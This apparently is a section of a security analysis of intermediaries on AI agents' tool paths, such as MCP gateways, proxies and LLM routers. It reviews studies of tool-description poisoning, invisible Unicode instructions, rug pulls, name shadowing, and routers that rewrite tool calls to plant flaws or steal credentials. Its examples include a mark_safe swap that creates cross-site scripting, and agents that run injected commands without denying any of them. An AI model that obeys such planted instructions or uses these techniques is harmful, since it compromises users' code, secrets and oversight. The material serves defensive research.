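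Gaikwad objects to passthrough because of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

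In Hardy's account, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output or any single permission. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not then make the compiler write to it.

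Gaikwad warns about MCP gateways that forward a client's token to a server without checking that the token was meant for that server, which may give the client access it should not have. According to the draft, credential injection avoids this class of attack entirely. That is true for misdirected tokens, but not for every confused deputy attack. A gateway that attaches the company's GitHub credential to a call, whichever repository the call names, is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Unless the gateway separately checks what the developer making the call may do, that developer, or anyone who alters the developer's calls, can use the company's access to reach repositories that are off limits.

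Narrower permissions would help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a retrieval agent that receives a "summarize" subtask and should not inherit write permission. In our example, a capability for `acme/auth` alone would stop the router from redirecting the bug report to `acme/website`, but not from adding a false statement to the report's body. To catch that, the permission would have to specify the exact text, which would effectively make it an integrity check. The permission would also need protection from the router, which could otherwise rewrite it along with the text, as the hospital agent did.

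The model can also be a confused deputy. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, observe that Hardy's problem had a deterministic solution, whereas a language model cannot reliably separate the data it should process from the instructions it should follow. If an intermediary adds an instruction to a tool result, the model may write a harmful call that every later hop delivers unchanged. A signature from the model provider would also be valid, because the model did write the call. The model's inputs therefore need protection as well as its tool calls.

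### Three objections

A company that runs the intermediary itself has less reason to worry that a stranger might alter messages for profit, and it can authorize its own gateway's changes. But the gateway at M.I.T. was faulty without a malicious operator, and self-hosted software can have security flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) counts eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, including one about a flaw that let any authenticated user make the proxy send out its provider keys. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal permissions even for traffic that never leaves its network, because it does not automatically trust internal traffic. Running the gateway also doesn't give the company control of a commercial router on the other path, where the change to `acme/website` took place.

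If an outside operator runs the intermediary, the company can vet that operator. Vetting reduces *p*, and it may be the most useful step available today for someone who uses a single router. Luo and colleagues argue that the gap exists even when every router complies with the rules, so closing it requires a new protocol rather than stricter vetting. They are right that an honest router gives the agent no more evidence than a dishonest one, but they are a little too dismissive of vetting, because an agent with an honest router does receive the right tool calls. The larger weakness is that vetting covers only the operators the company knows about. A router may buy its access from another router, and Christianson notes that parties are often unwilling to reveal whom they trust.

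Others put everything behind one gateway, a design that *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues for. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which holds a signed statement of what the session may do and blocks anything outside it. The model cannot get around the gateway by rewording its output. Dhamsania adds that a central gateway applies the same rules to every server, instead of depending on each server's developer. These are advantages for enforcing permissions, but *Bounded Agents* treats the gateway as an additional layer and keeps the tool server's own authorization in place.

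With one gateway, *n* = 1, so the integrity risk is *p*, not zero. Anyone who compromises that gateway can also reach every tool call. And the company may be wrong about how many intermediaries there are. A client configures only the first hop, as *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out, and the tool server's operator may have placed its own proxy in front of the server. Gaikwad's draft recommends that each intermediary add its name to a record that travels with the request, but requires this only of intermediaries that combine other intermediaries. An intermediary that overwrites the record instead of adding to it also erases every earlier hop.

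## Tool descriptions changed before the agent reads them

An intermediary can control what an agent does without altering a tool call, by changing the text the model uses to decide what to call. The company gateway, the team proxy and the router can each rewrite the definition of `create_issue`, and so can several parties further upstream.

### From the author to the model

A tool definition is written in the tool server's code. Some developers publish the server as a package for users to install, while others run it themselves and give users only a web address. Packages are easier to check, because registries such as npm publish a hash of each release. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) verified 122,656 MCP packages this way in *Ads for Agents*. A remote server sends its list of tools anew for each request, and the client has no published hash to compare it with.

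The official MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, cannot supply a reference copy of tool definitions because its record format has no field for them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions in any of them. A record gives the server's address or package name and a description of the whole server, which the registry limits to 100 characters, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026). A bad record can therefore send an agent to the wrong server, but it cannot change the description of a tool such as `create_issue`.

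| Step | Who can change the text there | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|
| The author publishes the server's code | The author, or anyone who takes over the author's account | The package's hash, if there is a package |
| The registry lists the server | The publisher, who can edit the address and the short description | That the publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name |
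| The "github" server answers `tools/list` | Whoever runs the server | The server's domain name, through TLS |
| The company gateway forwards the list | The gateway's operator | That the list came from the gateway |
| The team proxy merges it with other lists | The proxy's operator | That the list came from the proxy |
| The agent asks for approval and sends the definition on | The maker of the agent application | That the request carries a valid key |
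| The router forwards the request | The router's operator | That the key is valid and the definition is well formed |

The last row is easy to overlook. The router handles the definitions after the agent has received them and the developer has approved them.

### Why the wording matters

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that the model treats a tool's description as trusted context. It also reads all the descriptions together, so text about one tool can change how it uses another. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, gives the example of a harmless-looking unit converter whose description contains an instruction to copy an attacker on every message the model sends with a separate, trusted email tool. The instruction applies even if the agent never uses the converter, and a developer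 who inspected the email tool would find nothing wrong with it.

Honest developers sometimes accidentally write tool descriptions that can lead a model to call another server's tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) quotes the description of an email-listing tool, which includes an instruction to use another tool, `mark_email_as_handled`, to remove a message from the inbox. If a different server offers a tool with that name, the model may call the wrong one.

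In the running example, someone could add a sentence to the description of `jira__create_issue` telling the model to paste the project's configuration file into every bug report. The model might then write a call to `github__create_issue` with the file in the body. The call would pass every later check, as it would if the instruction were hidden in a tool result.

Attacks succeeded less often when the model saw fewer tool descriptions. *GatewayBench* tested seven gateways with attacks that place instructions either in tools or in the data that tools return. With GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, these attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time through gateways that list every tool and 30.9% through gateways that make the agent search for tools. Agents completed similar shares of ordinary tasks through both kinds (87.2% and 85.1%), so the difference doesn't simply reflect a less capable agent. Almost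 all of the difference came from attacks placed in tools. The researchers ran each test only once.

A search function protects the agent by keeping most descriptions, including malicious ones, out of the model's input. But it also gives the gateway more control over the descriptions that remain, and an agent that never sees the full list can't notice that a tool is missing.

### Four kinds of bad definition

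Only one of the following four cases is a failure of the path between the tool server and the agent.

| Case | Who wrote the text the model reads | Does it match what its origin published? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A malicious server | Yes |
| Rug pull | The approved server, after approval | Yes, but not what the user approved |
| Name shadowing | A different server from the one the user had in mind | Yes |
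| Rewriting on the path | An intermediary | No |

In tool poisoning, a malicious server publishes a tool definition that contains instructions for the model. If those instructions reach the agent unchanged, the path between server and agent has worked correctly. *MCPGuard* (2025) cites a case that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed, in which a tool named `get_fact_of_the_day` appeared to offer trivia but sent the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number.

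Overt poisoning seems to be rare in public listings. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, so the 95% confidence interval for the poisoning rate has an upper limit of 0.027%. That limit is a little low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, for which the same formula gives about 0.09%. The scanner also searches only for known patterns, so it would miss well-disguised instructions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found suspicious definitions in 18 listings across four unofficial registries. These include a deliberately vulnerable teaching project and five servers whose developers apparently mentioned other tools without realising the risk.

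A rug pull is a change that a server makes after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, counts changes to a tool's code or address as rug pulls, as well as changes to its description, and notes that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes. MCP lets a server announce a new tool list, but Rashidi explains that the announcement prompts the client to fetch the list again, not to ask the user for approval again. In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried rug pulls on agents using six different models without any added defence, and every attack succeeded.

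Name shadowing occurs when one server offers a tool under the same name as another server's tool and the agent calls the wrong one. *MCPGuard* attributes the problem to clients that don't separate names by server or verify where a tool came from. An attacker can also copy the tool's description and schema. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, says users and models would then find it virtually impossible to tell the two tools apart.

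An honest aggregator helps against shadowing that relies on two tools having the same name. All four gateways in GatewayBench that list every tool prevent such collisions by putting the server's name in front of the tool's name. The unit converter's description could still contain instructions about the email tool, which Rashidi also calls shadowing even though the two names differ.

In the remaining case, an intermediary rewrites an honest definition without authorization, which can look exactly like any of the other cases. If the company gateway adds an instruction to the description of `create_issue`, the "github" server appears to be malicious. If the gateway adds it after the developer has approved the tool, the server appears to have carried out a rug pull. If the team proxy swaps the destinations of `github__create_issue` and `jira__create_issue`, the developer sees the same symptoms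 as in name shadowing. In every case, the model receives a well-formed definition that doesn't show who wrote it.

A malicious server and a dishonest gateway need different remedies. Removing a malicious server removes its text, but if a gateway has rewritten the "github" server's definitions, removing that server would leave the gateway free to rewrite the next one's. A signature from the tool server would expose the gateway's edit, but it wouldn't stop a malicious server, which could sign its own poisoned text.

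A tool definition can mislead the model even when it comes from an honest server and arrives unaltered. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found widespread mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, including side effects that the descriptions omit.

### How often intermediaries rewrite definitions

No published study seems to compare the tool definitions servers send with the versions agents receive through aggregators or gateways in actual use. Liu and colleagues caught 2.1% of routers injecting code, but those routers altered model responses, so the figure doesn't measure changes to tool definitions.

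The largest collection of tool definitions comes from Pouryousef and colleagues, who contacted public endpoints in November 2026 and read the tool lists of 98,542 servers. They saw only the text a client would see, so if an endpoint was an aggregator or had a gateway in front of it, they could not know what the text had been earlier on the path. They found advertising in the metadata of 495 servers, so commercial text already reaches agents this way. They traced who had inserted the ads in tool results and packages, but not in metadata.

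GatewayBench comes closer in one respect, because its researchers controlled which tools went into each gateway. They reported how the gateways prefix and sort tool names, but not whether the gateways changed the descriptions.

A researcher could fairly easily check a public aggregator by putting a test server behind it and comparing the definitions the server sends with those the agent receives. Private gateways are harder to study, and 159,724 of the endpoints in the census by Pouryousef and colleagues required credentials. When a converter writes the definitions itself, as the gateway in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) does, there is no original to compare them with.

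### What the developer approves and what the model reads

Agent applications commonly ask the user to approve a server's tools once, then send the tool definitions to the model on every turn. Rashidi's July 2026 study examines a gap between these two steps. MCP does not require the text in the approval window to match the bytes the model receives. Unicode includes some characters that mainstream software does not display, and an attacker can use them to write an instruction after a harmless sentence. The user then sees only "Formats code neatly.", while the model also receives the instruction.

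Rashidi built a malicious server and a client that exchange real MCP messages, and used them to test eight ways of planting instructions. The techniques covered five places: a tool's description, its input schema, its name, an error message, and a description that changes after approval. The client recorded four observations for each technique.

| Observation | Techniques, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The planted text reached the model's input | 8 |
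| It passed a keyword filter | 4 |
| It was invisible in the approval view | 1 |
| MCP forced a new approval when a definition changed | 0 |

Four techniques got past the filter, but only the invisible text also got past the approval view. An attentive user could have noticed the other three, which used a parameter's description, a dangerous default value and a familiar tool name. The filter caught the remaining attacks without flagging any of 25 ordinary descriptions.

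Rashidi repeated the tests with three Python server libraries and got the same result from each for all 32 combinations of technique and observation. This is good evidence that the gap does not come from a bug in one library. But Rashidi overstates the libraries' independence by describing them as the work of three separate engineering teams. Two belong to the official MCP software kit, and the third uses that kit's message types.

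The approval view is the weakest part of the experiment. Rashidi simulated it with a function that removes invisible characters, so the invisible text was certain to go unnoticed. Rashidi argues that real approval windows would behave the same way because mainstream fonts have no symbols for these characters, but he or she did not test any commercial application. The experiment also did not involve a language model, so it shows that hidden instructions arrive but doesn't show whether a model would follow them.

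Rashidi's attacker controls the tool server and has no position on the network. Intermediaries widen the gap, because there may now be four versions of the definition:

```
"github" server publishes     version 1
company gateway forwards      version 2
team proxy forwards           version 3   (the developer approves this one)
router forwards               version 4   (the model reads this one)
```

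Rashidi proposes that approval windows show exactly the bytes that the model will receive. In this example, the window would accurately display version 3, but it would not reveal that the gateway or the team proxy had already changed the text, or show what the router was about to do. A dishonest router can add an instruction in plain English, without needing invisible characters, because the developer approved the definition before it reached the router.

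Rashidi also proposes that clients ask for approval again whenever a definition changes. This would catch a gateway that altered `create_issue` after the developer approved it, but not the router, because the agent would keep comparing version 3 with its own stored copy of version 3. These consequences follow from where the router sits on the path, and Rashidi did not test them.

### What the registry leaves to others

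According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. It leaves security scanning to package registries and "downstream aggregators", here meaning marketplaces that copy the registry's records and may add ratings or checks. (The team proxy is a different kind of aggregator; it merges the tools of running servers.) The documentation advises agent applications to get their listings from these marketplaces rather than the official registry.

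*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, published by Model Context Protocol, advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. In 2025, the security company Socket quoted a maintainer as saying that measures against tool poisoning were postponed until after the registry's first version.

This division of labour makes some sense, because a registry that holds no tool definitions cannot scan them. But the documentation says marketplaces can add checks and doesn't require them to. Package registries scan what they host, but a scan for vulnerable code may well miss an English sentence addressed to a model. A definition could therefore reach a company's agents without anyone reviewing it.

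OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) records a low-severity flaw in the ownership check in versions of the registry before 1.7.9. The registry normally checks with the site that hosts a packaged server to confirm that the publisher owns the package. If the site rejected the request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the check, so publishers could list packages they did not control under their own names.

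Registry records also change often enough for a one-time review to become outdated. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change altered the description or destination while the identifiers stayed the same. And 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine migration from a takeover. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, about 21% had changed in some way and 1.7% had moved to a different host.

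Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found slower change: 11.9% of records and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's percentages cover only servers with several versions, over a period of up to eleven months. Neither study covered the tool definitions that the model reads, which may change more or less often than the registry's short descriptions.

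A fixed version number does not guarantee fixed behaviour either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed specific versions of 16 published servers and repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 of their tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The sample was small and included web search and page-fetching tools, whose answers can change for innocent reasons. Still, a company that compared only tool definitions could miss such changes.

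### Descriptions written by the operator

*Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, September 2026) addresses a different worry. When an aggregator makes the agent search for tools, a publisher can word a description so that its tool ranks first, whether or not it suits the task. The paper's solution is an aggregator that ranks tools by descriptions its own operator has produced.

In this design, a language model controlled by the operator writes a new description of every tool. The model may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. The operator then signs the new descriptions. The agent sees only three tools, which let it search the catalogue, view its status and call the tools it finds. When the agent describes a task, Cartograph selects the most relevant servers, ranks their tools, checks the signatures and returns the best matches with their full schemas.

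Agyemang and colleagues tested Cartograph on 374 tools from 22 servers, using 49 queries they wrote themselves. The right tool appeared among the top five results for 81.6% of queries, compared with 59.2% for keyword matching. Each search used 475 tokens, compared with an estimated 42,450 for working from the full list.

However, these results do not really test the proposal, because they come from descriptions generated by a simple template, such as "Contains 4 tool(s)". A language model had rewritten only 119 of the 374 descriptions. Adding the rewritten descriptions to the catalogue reduced the top-five figure to 77.6%, because servers with richer descriptions displaced the others.

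The researchers also did not test Cartograph against a malicious publisher, and they acknowledge that a signed description does not show that the tool is harmless. The case for better ranking is still persuasive, since publishers can no longer write the text that determines their position. Protection against poisoned definitions is less certain. The operator's model reads the publisher's description, so instructions in it could influence the rewritten description. Cartograph also returns each tool's schema, and one of Rashidi's attacks used a parameter description containing an instruction to paste in the whole conversation, including any API keys. If Cartograph passes the publisher's schemas through unchanged, as it appears to, that instruction would still reach the agent.

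A company that deploys Cartograph for its own agents permits it to rewrite tool descriptions. But the agent then never sees the server's own wording, which makes an unauthorized edit upstream harder to notice. Cartograph verifies the signatures before it answers the agent, so they don't protect descriptions after that point, and the router could still alter one on its way to the model.

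## Tool calls and results changed in transit

A change to a finished tool call doesn't depend on the model, unlike a poisoned tool description, which works only if the model reads and acts on it. In the login-bug example, the router changed `acme/auth` to `acme/website` after the model had answered, and the agent ran the well-formed call it received.

### Why safety training does not help

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and distrust suspicious instructions. This training shapes the text a model generates, but the router changes that text afterward. If the model refuses a request, the router can discard the refusal and send the agent a tool call instead.

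Prompt injection, unlike changing messages in transit, works only if the model follows instructions that the attacker has placed in something it reads, such as a web page or a tool result. Some models are much less likely to do this than others. In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack 15 times on each of three AI applications. Prompt injection failed every time against Claude Desktop and succeeded every time against Cursor, a coding application. Changing messages between the application and a tool server succeeded every time on all three.

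A more careful model is a good defence against prompt injection but a poor one against a dishonest router, which can change a tool call after the model produces it. The model may still help a little on the next turn. The agent normally sends it the conversation history, including the altered call, and the model could object to an action it never proposed. But the history also goes through the router, which can restore the original call before the history reaches the model.

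### What 428 routers did

The best evidence that routers do this comes from Liu and colleagues. They bought access to 28 paid routers on the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They divide the attacks into two classes. In payload injection, the router changes a tool call. One variant replaces a software package that the agent is about to install, and the other alters calls only under certain conditions. In secret exfiltration, the router copies passwords or keys from the traffic without changing it, so the user has no altered message to find.

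For *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it while the agent worked on randomly selected tasks. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use either, so any use meant someone had taken them from the traffic.

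| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code injected into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injection only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Later use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Planted wallet drained | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. A customer who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have concluded that it did not alter calls.

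The wallet contained less than $50, but someone did take the money. The AWS results are harder to interpret because, as *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out, a router may pass traffic to another router, so any intermediary further along could have leaked the credential. In each of the 17 cases, someone used a secret sent through the router, but the router's operator may not have stolen it.

The thief does not have to be an intermediary, either. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reported that the security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets, and that attackers had used some of the secrets sent to three AI providers. OpenRouter removed three providers. Verifying every tool call would not have protected these secrets, because stealing them does not change the messages.

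### Why 9 in 428 is not a general rate

The sample doesn't support treating 2.1% (nine of 428) as the chance that any given intermediary is malicious. Liu and colleagues deliberately looked at the cheap end of the market, where sellers are often anonymous. Most of their routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. They did not test company gateways, invitation-only services, well-known products such as OpenRouter and LiteLLM, or any intermediary on the path to tool servers.

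One of the 28 paid routers in the sample was malicious, but the sample is too small to show whether paying makes users safer. Even if the 28 had been drawn at random from all paid routers, which they were not, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that are malicious would run from about 0.6% to 18%.

Other errors lead to undercounting. The researchers could find a conditional router only if their tests happened to meet its conditions, so nine is a minimum for this sample. They also counted a router only if it turned a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. A router that quietly moved a bug report to another repository would be tampering, but they would not have counted it.

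The risk to a typical user of this market also depends on how many customers the nine routers had. It would be lower than 2.1% if they had very few, and could be much higher if one of them was popular. The study shows that some people who sell or give away router access do rewrite tool calls, but it doesn't measure how common this is elsewhere.

### Honest routers with bad connections

A user who picks an honest router can still have a dishonest intermediary on the path. Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies to see how this might happen. In one, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of routers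 was using the key.

For the other study, the researchers set up poorly secured routers as decoys across 20 domains and 20 further addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, and other people later built them into working routes. The decoys processed about 2 billion billed tokens. The researchers could see 99 credentials in the traffic and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

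The people running these sessions had not chosen the researchers' decoys and probably didn't know they existed, since an agent's settings name only the first router. The researchers altered nothing, but they could have changed a command in each of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent would have run the changed command without a human checking it.

*The Cost of Proxies* goes too far in treating the decoy studies as a measure of how likely a normal router is to be drawn into an attack. Estimating that would require knowing how many routers could have forwarded traffic to the decoys and how many did. The 91% also doesn't cover all Codex users, and those who send their work through a chain of cheap routers may well be less cautious than average.

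Attackers also break into routers run by honest operators. Fu and colleagues recount how malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026 on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, and collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines that installed them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes further attacks on exposed AI systems, including the exploitation of LiteLLM gateways, credential harvesting and cryptomining. These attackers seem to have been after keys and computing power, but an intruder who controls a gateway can also rewrite what passes through it.

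### When the tests pass and the code is unsafe

Liu and colleagues found that some routers change tool calls. Luo and colleagues studied what a developer would notice if a router did this. They used their own router, so their results don't describe routers in the wild. They tested the same kind of change on three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two with open weights (GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5).

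Luo and colleagues' most realistic experiment used the Django bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. Django is a framework for building websites. The agent had to fix a bug, and the project's public tests showed whether it had succeeded. The router changed part of the fix to add a security flaw. A hidden security check, which the developer would not have, recorded whether the finished code was vulnerable. They repeated the experiment with APPS, a large set of programming exercises, using 100 problems for each model.

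| What was changed | Django: public tests passed | Django: hidden check defeated | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: hidden check defeated, among solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest run) | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's request to the model | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| The model's response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

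In the clearer of the two results, on APPS, changing the response lowered the pass rate by only three percentage points, and 99.7% of the solutions that passed contained the unwanted behaviour. The tests missed it because public tests for a programming exercise check whether the answers are right and aren't meant to check security. A developer who treats a passing test as permission to merge could therefore merge the unwanted behaviour.

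For Django, Luo and colleagues write that the router defeated the hidden check in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing". This can't be right, because the public tests passed in only 51.7% of cases. The share of fixes that both passed the public tests and were unsafe must be between 20.7% (69.0 + 51.7 − 100) and 51.7%, but it can't be determined more precisely from the published totals.

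The 69.0% also covers only cases where a suitable change was possible. Luo and colleagues started with 18 Django bugs and kept the 12 for which they could reliably force an unsafe edit. If we count the other six as failures for the attacker, the rate falls to about 46%. The sample is small as well. Twelve bugs and five models make 60 cases, each run once, and the reported confidence interval runs from 57.6% to 77.4%. Even so, the gap between 69.0% and the 10.5% in honest runs is much too large to be noise. (The 10.5% is not zero because models sometimes write insecure code without any help.)

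### One changed line

The bug known as django-16873 shows what such a change looks like. It concerns `join`, a small function that Django's page templates use to combine items into one piece of text. Luo and colleagues gave the bug to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with their router on the path. The model fixed `join` correctly. A nearby function, `escape_filter`, should have stayed as it was, but the router changed its last line:

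```
model's version      return conditional_escape(value)
agent received       return mark_safe(value)
```

If a stranger posts a comment containing program code on a website, `conditional_escape` converts the code's special characters so that visitors' browsers show it as ordinary text. `mark_safe` marks the text as already safe, so Django doesn't convert it. With the changed line, the browser may run the stranger's code for everyone who opens the page. Attackers can use this flaw, called stored cross-site scripting, to take over visitors' accounts.

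Claude Code applied the edit as if the model had written it. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. This happened with all five models.

Luo and colleagues conclude that nothing a developer routinely inspects would reveal the change, including the diff, which lists every changed line. This doesn't follow in the django-16873 case. A diff made on the developer's own machine doesn't pass through the router, and it would show a new line in `escape_filter`, a function unrelated to the bug. A reviewer who knows Django might well question the use of `mark_safe`. Luo and colleagues also concede that a monitor reading the edits could catch some of them. Their conclusion is sound for a developer who relies on the tests and the agent's summary, as many developers do when they let an agent work unattended.

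### Redirecting other kinds of agents

Luo and colleagues also tested other kinds of agents on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten types. Changing one field of the response made the agent carry out the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection and 28.1% for prompt injection through the data an agent reads.

Luo and colleagues say the two attacks are not compared like for like, because prompt injection has to get past the model's training and the router does not. The figures therefore don't show that a dishonest router is twice as skilled an attacker. The results for the most resistant model are more useful. Direct prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 only 20.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models, but the router still redirected it in 61.9% of tasks. For the other four models, the router succeeded in 94.4% to 99.4%.

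On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 test cases in areas such as banking and travel, the router's attacks succeeded in 72.5% of cases. The agent also completed the user's own task 50.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection. A user whose task gets done has less reason to check what else the agent did. But the agent failed at the user's task about half the time, so many of these attacks would have left some visible trace.

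The models are no longer the newest, and a better model would probably resist prompt injection better. There is little reason to expect a better model to help as much against a router, because the router can change even a perfect answer before the agent receives it.

### Did the agents run the altered calls?

Liu and colleagues used their own router to test attacks on four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, with 1,000 requests for each type of attack. None of the programs checked whether a response matched what the model had produced, and for the two kinds of injection, at least 99.6% of altered calls arrived in a usable form. The researchers measured only delivery. An altered call does no damage until the agent runs it, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have prevented that.

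In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested what happens after a router adds malicious tool calls to a coding agent's session. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running harmful code, adding bugs, stealing private data, and installing compromised software. They set Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode to work on three real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, and the router added one malicious call to each run. To make sure that any difference came from the router, they first recorded an ordinary session and then replayed the model's responses.

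Altered responses changed what the agents executed. The main experiment tested four agents, each set to act without approval, and four ways of altering the response, for 19,200 runs in all. None of the agents denied any malicious call. In one run, an agent was reading the source code of SQLFluff, a tool that checks database queries, to fix a false warning. On the fourth turn, the router inserted a command to download a program from the internet and run it. The command was unrelated to the bug, but the agent executed it and carried on.

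The agents denied nothing in 19,200 runs, which reflects how these programs work rather than luck. That result was close to guaranteed in the mode where an agent runs everything. The stricter modes are a more informative test, and the agents denied nothing there either. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to let it read files without changing them, but it enforces this limit by instructing the model, which doesn't help when the call didn't come from the model. Some agents can have a second AI review risky actions, but the review requests went through the same router, so they were exposed to tampering too.

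Fu and colleagues also looked at whether a user would notice the malicious call. With Claude Code and four models, the call lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A user who checked only whether the bug was fixed would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Fu and colleagues left out the mode in which a person approves each action, because they wanted to study automated behaviour. A person might have refused to download an unknown program, although a subtler change, such as a different repository name, would be easier to miss. The main experiment also can't show whether a live model would have noticed the strange command in its history and warned the user, because the model's later responses came from a recording. In a further experiment, they added filters and independent reviewers, which stopped some of the calls but far from all.

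### Changes between the agent and the tool server

On the other path in our example, the team proxy and the company gateway carry tool calls to the "github" server and bring back the results. Either could change `acme/auth` to `acme/website`, as the router did, with the same effect on GitHub. But the agent's log would then contain the right repository, whereas it contains the wrong one when the router makes the change. A developer who checked the agent's log would conclude that everything went as planned. The change would be visible only in the server's log or the issue itself.

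Results travel in the other direction, and the model reads them. Whether the model's training matters therefore depends on what the intermediary changes:

| What the intermediary changes | Who acts on it | Does it have to persuade the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's response | the agent | No |
| A call on its way to the tool server | the tool server | No |
| A result, by adding an instruction | the model | Yes |
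| A result, by changing a fact | the model | Hardly, since there is nothing to refuse |

The last row is easy to underestimate. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks which electronic doors in a building Emma can open. The agent calls a tool to look up Emma's passkey, but the tool returns John's. The agent then searches the database for that passkey and gives the user a list of John's doors. The agent's code is correct and the query runs without errors, but the answer is false. In this experiment the tool server itself was malicious, but a gateway that replaced Emma's passkey with John's would have produced the same answer through no fault of the server's owner.

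An instruction added in transit is ordinary prompt injection by another route. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses a test in which an adversary, positioned where a proxy would be, intercepts a tool's output and changes it before the agent reads it. In the paper's example, the malicious instruction is inside an otherwise normal reply from a tool that searches a user's notes. But the attack still works only if the model follows the instruction, and the paper is mainly about detecting misbehaving agents from the model's internal activity.

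The router can also change tool results, because the agent sends them through the router to the model. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, the router altered the agent's *request*. This succeeded in 98.9% of tasks on ASB and 55.6% of the Django cases, but never on APPS, which suggests that the effect of changing what the model reads depends heavily on the task.

### How much thinner the evidence is

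*MCPSecBench* comes closest to a direct test of changed messages on the tool path. Yang and colleagues begin from a formal requirement for every message *m*:

Received(*m*) ⇒ Sent(*m*).

Every message a client or server receives must come from an authenticated counterpart and arrive unmodified. The attack broke this requirement in all 15 attempts on each of the three applications.

That perfect score means less than it appears to. The benchmark counts any violation of a requirement as a successful attack, even if the altered message that gets through does no harm. The attack also comes from an intruder on the connection, not from an intermediary that the user installed. For an aggregator, the requirement is also ambiguous because it depends on which party is the counterpart. It forbids even harmless prefixes if the counterpart is the "github" server, but allows any rewriting if it is the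 team proxy.

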